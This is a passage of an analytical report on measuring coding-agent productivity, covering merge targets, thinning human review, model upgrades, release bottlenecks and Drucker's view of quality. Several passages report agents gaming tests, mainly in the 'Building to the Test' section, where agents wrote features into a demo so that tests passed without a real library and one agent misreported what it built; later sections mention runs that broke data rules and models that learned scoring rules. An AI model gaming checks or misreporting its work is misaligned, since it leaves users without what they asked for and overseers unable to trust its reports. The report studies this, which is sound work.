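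Engineers also do not appear to have filled their quota with trivial maintenance, such as updating the version numbers of outside software. At the level of AI use in April 2026, new features per developer had grown 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The timing is further evidence against gaming, because output changed little when the company announced the target and rose when individual developers started using AI.

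These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but none of them measures the value of the new code. Ten web-shop reports that nobody opens would still pass, because each is a new feature of normal size that an agent can build within ordinary working hours. To judge their value, the researchers would have needed to know who asked for the reports and what customers did with them, but they did not have the company's issue tracker or release records.

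The larger pull requests can also be interpreted in more than one way. They contained more lines but changed no more files, which He and colleagues acknowledge may mean that the AI wrote more verbose code, like the 19-line version of `unpaid_total`.

The bug fixes are even harder to interpret. Developers may have finally had time for old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones that AI had introduced. In the second case, the faults would have raised the official measure of productivity. To test this, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The developers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but the number of new features they opened rose by about the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, but the test did not establish whether a fix concerned the same code, and it missed fixes by other developers. *Who Finishes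 the Job?* (2026) describes a closer check, in which human annotators and an AI model compare two pull requests and decide whether the later one directly fixes the earlier one.

### Fewer people read the code

As merges rose, the company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

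The remaining human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about 50%. Multiplying these shares by the number of pull requests per developer gives a rough picture of how much of the additional output people examined:

| Monthly pull requests per active developer | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Increase |
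|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1-fold |
| With any human review | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.6-fold |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.1-fold |

Although the shares are approximate and may not come from exactly the same months, the number of pull requests clearly doubled while the number that received a written comment hardly changed.

The last row is too strict a measure of output, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. AI reviewers also catch some faults. But a merge in April 2026 was weaker evidence that a person had examined the code than a merge in early 2025 was, so the two totals aren't quite comparable.

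The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one declined slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because the company would probably have reverted more changes if weaker review had let many more serious faults through. But teams usually revert a change because it soon breaks something visibly. They seldom revert code for being hard to understand, and they can't revert a change over a fault that nobody has noticed. Merged reverts also count toward the target, and reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, so they contributed a little to the increase the company wanted.

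Developers wrote code faster with AI, but their AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than their other pull requests of similar size. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output.

### Who accepts agents' work in public projects

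In public projects, a person nearly always decides whether to merge an agent's pull request. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) reports that automated accounts merged only 54 of agents' pull requests, or 0.24% of the total, and a person had already reviewed 33 of these. But the person who merges a pull request is often the one who submitted it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters merged 78% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 58% of people's.

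The kind of review differs more than the amount. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares merged pull requests by agents and by people, averaged across projects:

| Human review before the merge | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only by the pull request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| By one other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| By several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

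Somebody other than the author took part in about a quarter of the agents' pull requests and almost half of the people's. A manager who checked only whether a human had reviewed the code would miss this, because the agents' and people's pull requests differed little on that measure.

AI tools do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of reviewed pull requests by agents had received comments only from AI, compared with 53% of those by people in the same projects. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to try again. But comments don't capture all human oversight, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

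The agent's way of working also affects how much review is visible. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by hand and found no visible round of feedback or correction by a reviewer in 79% of them. One or the other appeared in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but in only 1 of Codex's 167. Developers may have corrected Codex's code privately before opening the pull request, so these counts don't show that it needed fewer corrections.

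### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

If merges measure useful output, a better model should lead to more of them. Hua tested this by treating a suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a natural experiment. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and three days later a US export-control directive cut off every customer's access for 19 days. The directive changed which model developers could use, while the developers and their projects stayed the same.

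The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. During the suspension, when their pull requests named a Claude model, it was usually Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 had beaten that model by 10.8 points. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. The developers also didn't slow down while access was suspended. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests each per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward.

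These averages partly reflect limited use of the model. When access returned, 27% of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5, compared with 82% in its first three days. After adjusting for this, Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model, with a plausible range from −2.6 to +8.0. Data from the suspension alone therefore can't rule out a useful improvement.

Hua also studied five model upgrades between April and September 2026. Each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, and the main Opus line rose from 53.4% to 89.9% over four upgrades. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (plausible range −1.9 to +0.2). With a sixth upgrade included, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the plausible range was −4.9% to +10.2%.

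Of 2,019 merged pull requests examined from the suspension study, 95% were merged by whoever opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened.

Developers were already merging nearly all of their pull requests when they used the older models. In the week before an upgrade, 94.5% of the pull requests by developers who later switched merged within seven days. For 84% of these developers, every pull request merged within that time.

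### Two explanations for the flat result

One explanation is that the better models added little to this work. Hua thinks developers probably give agents mostly tasks that the older models can already handle. If Opus 4.8 can repair the web shop's export, a more capable model will not repair it any more completely. The developers didn't appear to choose harder tasks after switching, since the length of their descriptions and the share of new features barely changed. The benchmark gains may also have exaggerated the models' progress, given that OpenAI found about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken.

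Some of the other results support this explanation. Before the upgrades, 77% of pull requests merged within an hour, which left plenty of room for improvement, but that share did not rise. Automatic checks are more informative because they don't depend on the author's opinion. About 19% of the pull requests that ran such checks had at least one failure, and the upgrades changed this share by +0.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +2.0. If the new models had prevented even a tenth of these failures, the share would have fallen by 1.9 points, which is outside that range.

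The other explanation is that an improvement could not show up in the merge rate. Because 94.5% of pull requests already merged, even a perfect model could have raised the rate by no more than 5.5 points. This ceiling is only part of the problem. If the new models had led developers to merge one in ten of the pull requests that otherwise went unmerged, the rate would have risen by about 0.55 points, and the upgrade results make even that small a rise unlikely. Developers may also leave a pull request unmerged because they changed plans or lost interest, which no model can prevent.

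Self-merging is the more serious limitation. Suppose the older model repairs the export with clumsy code after two corrections from the engineer, and the newer one writes a clean repair on its first attempt. The engineer merges both, so each counts as one success, and the merge rate doesn't reflect the time saved or the better code. Hua accepts that the estimates will be too small if the differences between models appear mainly when somebody else reviews the work.

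Time saved could still lead to more merges per week, but the study could easily have missed such a gain. Its plausible range extends to 10.2%, not far below the 12% increase that He and colleagues estimated when developers first started using AI. Upgrading from a good model to a better one should normally have a smaller effect than that. Hua also looked at only one week after each upgrade, whereas most of the gain at the company with the mandate came over months of use.

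That company's data can't settle the question, because each new model arrived while developers were also rapidly increasing their use of AI. When He and colleagues tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

Hua's results are good evidence that higher benchmark scores did not lead to a higher merge rate for these developers, but much weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the developers did not get more work done. The sample is also unusual because most of the work was in the developers' own repositories, and the study could identify the model only if the pull request description named it, as only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests do. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give both models the same tasks and ask maintainers to review the results without knowing which model wrote them.

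Merge rates can also mislead a buyer who wants to rank models. On seven days in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, so ranking by merge rate would have put the older model first. Much of that difference came from who was using each model and in which repositories. When Hua compared the two models within the same developer and repository, the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

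## From code written to software released

Users don't benefit from a code change, even a merged one, until it is released. Before then, someone has to review it, combine it with everyone else's changes, test the result and decide when to release it. Coding agents have made first drafts much easier to produce. But according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, the delays in shipping always came from other steps, such as product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes.

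### One slow stage

Suppose the web shop's engineers write 10 changes a week. The shop's only reviewer can review 12, and its tester can prepare 15 for release. The shop releases 10 changes a week, because it can't release more than the engineers write. With an agent, the engineers write 30.

| Changes per week | Written | Reviewer capacity | Tester capacity | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
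| With the agent | 30 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| With the agent and a second reviewer | 30 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| With the agent, if each review takes 50% longer | 30 | 8 | 15 | 8 |

The engineers write three times as much, but releases rise by only 20%, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 18 a week. Hiring a second reviewer helps until testing becomes the slowest stage. If the agent's drafts are harder to review, the shop may release less than before. A manager who counted changes written would report the same threefold gain in all three cases.

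Real teams are more flexible than this, because engineers who spend less time writing code can spend more reviewing each other's work. But the gain is still limited. If a change takes six hours to write and four to review, test and release, a tool that reduced the writing time to zero would let the same people finish at most 2.5 times as many changes.

### Three generations of tools on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much such gains shrink in practice. It combines the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot, and distinguishes three generations of tools. Autocomplete is the code completion that Copilot offered in 2022. Interactive agents edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request.

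The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output changed from that developer's own average before adoption. The table gives the average increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

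| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

*The sums use unrounded figures.*

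The cumulative increase in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three. The corresponding increases with all three are about 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

The paper reports a 20% rise in releases for interactive agents alone and a 30% rise when autocomplete is included. The 741% rise in lines is also for interactive agents alone. Neither release figure includes autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. A person can release an autonomous agent's work, but the researchers couldn't isolate its contribution. A fairer comparison also leaves autonomous agents out of the commit figure. Commits then rise by about 145% and releases by 30%, so the increase is still much smaller for releases than for commits.

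The 20% also varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. Releases are rare, and the researchers had to drop everyone who had made none in the weeks before adoption. For the agents, the analysis of releases therefore included only about 12% as many developers as the analysis of commits.

These percentages also don't describe GitHub's total output. Every developer counts equally, so if one goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. The equal weighting matters because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% in commits from interactive agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%.

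Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to account for most of the 109%. Comparing different years is riskier, because the estimated effect of AI also includes the effect of anything else that changed developers' work in 2025 but not in 2024.

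Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among the earliest Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but they had no comparison group that kept using the older model. Hua found that later model upgrades made little difference to the share of pull requests that merged. Both findings could be right, since a better model can help developers write more code without changing how often they accept the result.

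### How strongly the later stages limit the gain

Economists call this the weak-link problem. When each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, more of one can only partly replace the other. Demirer and colleagues describe the gain that passes from one stage to the next with this formula:

gain at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grew, and θ is how strongly the next stage depends on that output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of it can make up for scarce human effort. When σ is zero, the slower input strictly limits the next stage's output, as in the web shop example. When σ is above 1, that output could grow without limit as the supply of code grows.

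The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the output of one stage then raises the output of the next by about 43%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%. The researchers treat lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases as six successive stages. Applying the formula five times in a row gives the following increases:

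| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

By this formula, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9% if nobody worked differently at the later stages. Interactive agents increased releases by more than that, presumably because they also help with later work, such as summarizing changes for a reviewer. The bottleneck can therefore move as agents take over more of the process.

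The good fit for autocomplete is only modest support for the theory, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results. They call the exercise suggestive. The exercise also assumes that people don't shift time from writing code to reviewing it, though a sensible team would.

A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that agents write longer code, so line counts overstate the initial gain. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate lines and files. But longer code doesn't by itself create more commits or pull requests, and with interactive agents the gain still falls from 109% for commits to 20% for releases.

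### More apps, but no more use

Released software may also go unused, so Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

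The researchers could measure use everywhere except SourceForge. They added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months, and the totals did not rise in any of the three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

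The additional products may be worse, or people may simply not have found them, since attention doesn't double when the number of apps does. The data can't separate these two explanations. Demirer and colleagues also rule out that users benefited from apps better suited to their needs, arguing that such apps should have found at least a modest audience. That seems too strong, especially for Apple's store, where the researchers counted ratings and not downloads. An app could be very useful to eight people who use it every day and never rate it.

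The marketplaces also leave out working software that companies build for their own staff or run on their own servers, such as the web shop's order export.

### Resolved issues at 718 companies

Companies usually record such work as tickets in an issue tracker. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies, covering January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing engineers' work. They could follow a change from the code to Jira, a widely used issue tracker, where a company normally resolves a ticket once the work is running in its product. They also counted resolved "epics", or whole projects or features.

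Chen and Stratton compared companies that had adopted AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. This works if the companies would otherwise have developed similarly. They argue that the timing of adoption is partly arbitrary, because security checks and legal approval take much longer at some companies than at others.

After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These increases are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they cover everyone at a company, including engineers who hardly used the agent. Resolved issues and epics rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant.

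Finished work may still have increased, by 8% for example, because the estimates rule out only increases of more than 12%. Even a 12% increase would be only about half the rise in pull requests, so at least half of that rise did not show up as finished work.

If issues became larger, counting them would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no evidence that the average had changed. This is a useful check on the amount of work, but it doesn't measure whether customers valued it.

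### Why finished work fell behind

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The additional revisions suggest that the drafts had become worse. A shortage of reviewers would make changes wait longer, but it wouldn't obviously lead reviewers to ask for more revisions, and overworked reviewers might ask for fewer. At the company with the merge target, He and colleagues found that written comments became rarer as the number of pull requests grew. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Chen and Stratton's paper, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. If that is correct, larger changes don't explain the additional revisions.

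Reviewers may also have examined agents' code more suspiciously, or asked more questions because the engineer who submitted it couldn't explain it. The evidence on quality has shifted since Jellyfish announced an earlier version of the study, with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

Weak drafts and scarce reviewers also make each other worse. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whose project had one approver, who could review their work about once a week. Each request for changes could therefore add another week. Hiring reviewers would shorten the wait, but better drafts would leave less to review. A company that only adds reviewers may be paying people to correct mistakes that the agent could have avoided.

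Pipeline Mag mentions another possible cause, that some companies tightened their approval rules after outages. Stricter rules would lengthen reviews and delay finished work even if the drafts were as good as before. If a company tightened its rules because it no longer trusted its agents' code, the delay is a real effect of using agents. If it did so for an unrelated reason at about the same time, the study could wrongly attribute the delay to the agents.

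Some of the gain may come later. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect on releases builds up gradually after a developer adopts an agent. An epic can take months, and agents were still new to many companies in March 2026. Delay is a weaker explanation for small issues, which a team can often finish within days. Agents have also improved since then, so newer ones may write drafts that need fewer corrections.

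Companies can benefit in ways that neither study would count as output. An engineer might use an agent to write better tests, investigate a fault or clean up old code without opening a ticket. A company could also do the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment, but their estimate for engineers only rules out a decline of more than 13.8%. If a company resolved as many issues as before with 10% fewer engineers, each engineer would resolve 11% more.

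Scarce review and weaker drafts have the most direct support as explanations for the gap between code written and software released, because Chen and Stratton observed changes in the reviews themselves. Approval rules, delays and uncounted benefits could each explain part of the gap, but the studies don't show how much.

### Releases and tickets are counts too

Releases and resolved issues still vary in size. A release can contain one corrected spelling mistake or a year's work. If the web shop publishes the same changes weekly instead of monthly, it has about four times as many releases, but the count stays the same if it puts three times as many features into each monthly release. Lines rose much more than releases in Demirer and colleagues' study, so the average release probably contained more code, though nobody measured whether it contained more useful features.

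Many online services publish changes continuously without recording each one as a release on GitHub, so their customers may get improvements every day while the release count stays at zero.

Counting tickets, like counting merged pull requests, can reward making mistakes and splitting work into smaller pieces. Chen and Stratton's estimate of how long each issue takes would correct for much of the splitting, since smaller issues should take less time. It would not correct for mistakes, because repairing one could take a full day of work that a better first attempt would have made unnecessary.

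Even usage figures can be misleading. Staff at the web shop might download the order export three times a day because it keeps dropping the last row. Once the shop released a fix, they would need only one download a day, so usage would fall by two thirds even though the export had improved.

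## Drucker's rule on quality, and where agents differ from knowledge workers

Even counts close to the customer, such as releases and usage, depend on someone deciding what a good result is. In *Knowledge-Worker Productivity*, Drucker (1999) argued that in knowledge work this decision has to come before any counting. He was writing about people such as nurses, surgeons and engineers, and only part of his argument applies to coding agents.

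### Manual work and knowledge work

Drucker credits the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor with starting a fifty-fold rise in the productivity of manual workers. Taylor divided a job into motions, timed them, removed the unnecessary ones and redesigned the tools. This method works when the task is already known. Workers who fit wheels on an assembly line don't have to decide what to do next, because the car and the wheel arrive in front of them. A nurse, by contrast, usually has to choose between sitting with a patient and filling out paperwork.

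In a factory, quality is a minimum standard, so a manager can reject the items that fall below it and count the rest. In most knowledge work, Drucker writes, quality is "the essence of the output". For a medical laboratory, the number of tests it runs matters much less than how many of the results are reliable.

Drucker lists six factors that determine the productivity of knowledge workers:

1. They have to ask what the task is.
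2. They have to manage themselves and take responsibility for their own productivity.
3. Continuing innovation has to be part of their work.
4. They have to keep learning and keep teaching.
5. Their productivity is not primarily a matter of quantity, and quality is at least as important.
6. Their employer has to treat them as an asset and not as a cost.

### Whether quality comes first

Drucker writes in his fifth factor that quality is "at least as important" as quantity, so the two could be equal. But he then writes that knowledge work has to "aim first at obtaining quality", and that one can ask about volume only afterward.

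The two claims are compatible because a manager could give quality and quantity equal weight and still have to define quality first. For example, the web shop can't count its working exports until it decides whether an export without its last row works.

Drucker also says the aim should be optimum, if not maximum, quality. Aiming for the maximum is harder to defend, because the last small improvement to a report that few people read may take more effort than it is worth.

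Drucker considered defining the task a bigger difficulty than measuring quality, because people disagree about it more sharply. In the 1920s, AT&T took about five years to realize that its technicians' task was to create satisfied customers, not to install and repair telephones, and several more years to define quality. Supervisors first inspected perhaps every 20th or 30th job, which annoyed both technicians and customers. The company next defined quality as an absence of complaints, but found that only extremely unhappy customers complained. Finally, it had technicians call customers a week or so after the job to ask whether they were satisfied. A software company that judges its agents' code by how rarely it reverts a change is still using the equivalent of AT&T's complaint count.

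Drucker's evidence consists of individual cases. In one, about 25 orthopedic surgeons began to share operating rooms, standardize their tools and review one another's operations every three months. They did almost four times as much work at half the cost, with better results for patients. The case had no comparison group, and the surgeons changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the attention to quality contributed.

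### Smith and Carette's formula

Smith and Carette used Drucker's article to redefine productivity for research software. Their version of the fifth factor is the weaker claim, that quality should count at least as heavily as quantity. Productivity (P) is still output (O) divided by input (I), but they define both terms differently:

I = ∫₀ᵀ H(t) dt

O = ∫₀ᵀ Σ S_c(t) × K_c(t) dt

P = O ÷ I

H is the number of hours available from everyone on the project. For each class of users c, S is their satisfaction, which stands in for quality, and K is the practical knowledge they get from the project, including its documentation. The sum covers all classes of users, and the integrals run from the start of the project to a future date T. The result is measured in "satisfying reusable knowledge per hour".

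Suppose the web shop's order export contains 10 units of practical knowledge for its one class of users, whose satisfaction is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the last row is missing. The export then contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2 units a month, or 24 a year. A repair that raises satisfaction to 0.9 increases the contribution to 108 units a year, whether it changes 2 lines of code or 200.

Because the formula multiplies satisfaction by knowledge, software that satisfies nobody scores zero, however much of it there is. When satisfaction is above zero, though, quantity can make up for quality, since 20 units of knowledge at a satisfaction of 0.45 score the same as 10 units at 0.9. Drucker puts quality first, but under this formula an agent that produced large amounts of mediocre work could still score well.

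Smith and Carette present the formula as a way to reason about productivity, because nobody can yet measure all its terms directly. For coding agents, the input would also have to change. H includes only people's hours, so a company that replaced almost all of those hours with tokens would appear enormously productive however much it spent on the tokens. Boehm's definition avoids this problem because its inputs include computers.

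### Defining an agent's task

Drucker's question about the task also applies to agents, but people have to answer it for them. Drucker thought only knowledge workers themselves could define their task. An agent often lacks the information to do this because nobody has written it down. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that the only way to learn why some code looks as it does is to ask the developer who wrote it, and that "the model has no way to ask". Some teams therefore set up their agents to stop and consult a person instead of guessing, and 83.5% of the practitioners in a follow-up survey considered this effective.

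Even with clear instructions, an agent may work toward a test score instead of following them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot CLI rebuild a data table as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. They ran it nine times each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behavior through a demo program that was supposed to use the library.

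In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't see the test code. Agents used the tests in 11 of these runs and passed 221 or 222 each time. But in seven of the 11, at least one of the table's four main features worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo, while the library's own version was missing or unused. When the researchers disabled the unused versions, the test results stayed the same.

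The study shows that work can get a nearly perfect score and still lack what the user requested. It covers only one task and two models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Responsibility and innovation

Self-management applies only partly to agents. An agent chooses which files to read and which commands to run, but for Drucker autonomy also involves responsibility for the result, which an agent can't bear. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that legally certifies a contribution. The person who submits the code has to review it, add the line and take full responsibility.

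AT&T could eventually leave quality control to its technicians, but an agent's own account of its work is less dependable. In one run that Ma and colleagues studied, the agent reported building the table from standalone parts, although it had put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and had created no library.

Drucker's point about innovation also applies in part to agents, because they make it easier to try an idea but a person usually decides which ideas to try. In the JetBrains survey by Agarwal and colleagues, respondents reported work they would otherwise have skipped in 58% of their evaluations of coding agents. Of 44 descriptions of such work, 23% mentioned prototypes and experiments. A prototype may save a team from a bad decision, but a count of merged code doesn't include it if the team discards it.

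### Learning and teaching

Using a model doesn't change its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. An agent that starts a new session therefore has no memory of last week's repair unless it still has access to its earlier conversation, files or notes.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a record helps. Five agents worked through series of related machine-learning tasks, once with their earlier conversations and files and once with a fresh start for every task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, usually 30 minutes per task, solutions from the agents with a history scored 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still had one. The history helped agents find good solutions sooner but didn't consistently improve their final scores,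 although most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

Stored lessons can also make an agent perform worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that saved instructions from its code repairs. The agent's average score was slightly lower when it used every instruction for every task than when it never updated its memory. Retrieving instructions only for tasks of the same kind gave an average score 0.063 higher than using them all, and 0.055 higher than never updating the memory.

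Teams also teach agents differently from people. Lyu and colleagues found that teams put project rules and common pitfalls in written instructions for their agents, which they keep under version control like code. Developers may learn less in return, since they often accept working code before they understand it, which the researchers call "comprehension debt". This lowers output in Smith and Carette's formula, because developers are also users of the software and gain less practical knowledge from it.

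### Quality when code is cheap

Of Drucker's rules, the one on quality applies best to agents. If anyone can produce another thousand lines for a few dollars, the number of lines is an even poorer guide to what a customer gains. In the survey of experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 67 respondents named quality attributes such as correctness and readability as priorities when working with agents, while 37 named other attributes such as productivity.

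But some of an agent's work is closer to manual work. Drucker recognized that many jobs combine knowledge work and manual work, and he recommended Taylor's methods for the manual part. Suppose the web shop has to replace an outdated command in 400 places, and a reliable test shows whether each replacement works. The task is already defined and each replacement only has to meet a minimum standard, so counting replacements is reasonable. Counting is much less suitable when someone still has to decide what the shop's new payment system should do.

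### Why an agent is not an asset in Drucker's sense

Drucker wanted companies to treat knowledge workers as assets because these workers own the knowledge they work with and can take it to another employer. An agent can't resign, and a competitor can rent the same one. It is mostly a cost to the company that rents it, so trying to reduce that cost makes sense.

The company can still lose what it relies on. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues that when a provider updates its model, a whole system can get better or worse even though the team has changed nothing. The engineers and the material that any agent can use, such as specifications and tests, are more durable assets. P8, the interviewee whose organization projected 15 million lines a month, imagines keeping this material and regenerating the code when newer libraries appear, which would make lines of existing code worth very little.

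### Repeated trials from the same starting point

A buyer can have an agent repair the same fault ten times, restoring the old code and starting a new session each time, whereas a programmer would remember the first repair. Two programmers also seldom get the same tasks, so a comparison of their output partly reflects who got the easier work.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points in a single run can be luck. Turning the randomness setting down to zero did not remove the variation.

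Repeated runs also allow two additional measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If c of m recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. If an agent repairs the shop's export in 6 of 10 attempts, its pass@3 is 1 − 4 ÷ 120, or 97%, and its pass^3 is 20 ÷ 120, or 17%. Pass@3 matters if an engineer can recognize a good repair among three attempts, but a shop that wants to let the agent work unattended should look at pass^3.

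One agent in the study passed 34.4% of the tasks on average. It passed 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The gap was narrower for a stronger agent, which averaged 63.5% and passed 76.2% at least once and 49.1% all five times. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with a wider range of coding tasks, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when an agent has to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

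Ranking agents on a single task can take many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran all six pairings 52 times. Results typically varied more between identical runs than between the pairings' averages. With three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Repeating a task this often is affordable with software agents. In one comparison, the job cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, so a hundred runs would cost $8 with the first and $186 with the second.

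Repeatable trials considerably weaken the case against using counts to rank agents on a fixed set of tasks, because they remove differences in workload and average out luck. Trials don't always start from the same point, though, because a provider can change a hosted model between runs.

Repetition also can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. In the flight-delay study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on how the agent could use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how agents reached their passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and classified 10.7% of the passing runs as lucky, for example because the agent had retried blindly or skipped verification. When it ranked eight models by the quality of their process instead of their pass rate, some moved by as many as five places. A patch found by luck may still be correct, so this ranking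 isn't necessarily better for a buyer who cares only about the result.

None of this makes a company's monthly count of merged pull requests much more useful as a measure, because each customer complaint normally arrives only once and one agent may get all the difficult ones.

### Incentives without a career

A programmer may pad code to look productive before a promotion. Training can have a similar effect on an agent, even though it has no career to protect. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers widely regard passing tests as the most reliable reward when they train models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, but a working test doesn't necessarily match the instructions. If a wrong patch passes, training makes similar patches more likely.

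One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that companies optimize so heavily for public benchmarks that a benchmark stops being a useful reference within about a quarter. Another described a model that scored highly because it had learned the scoring rules, although its actual results were terrible.

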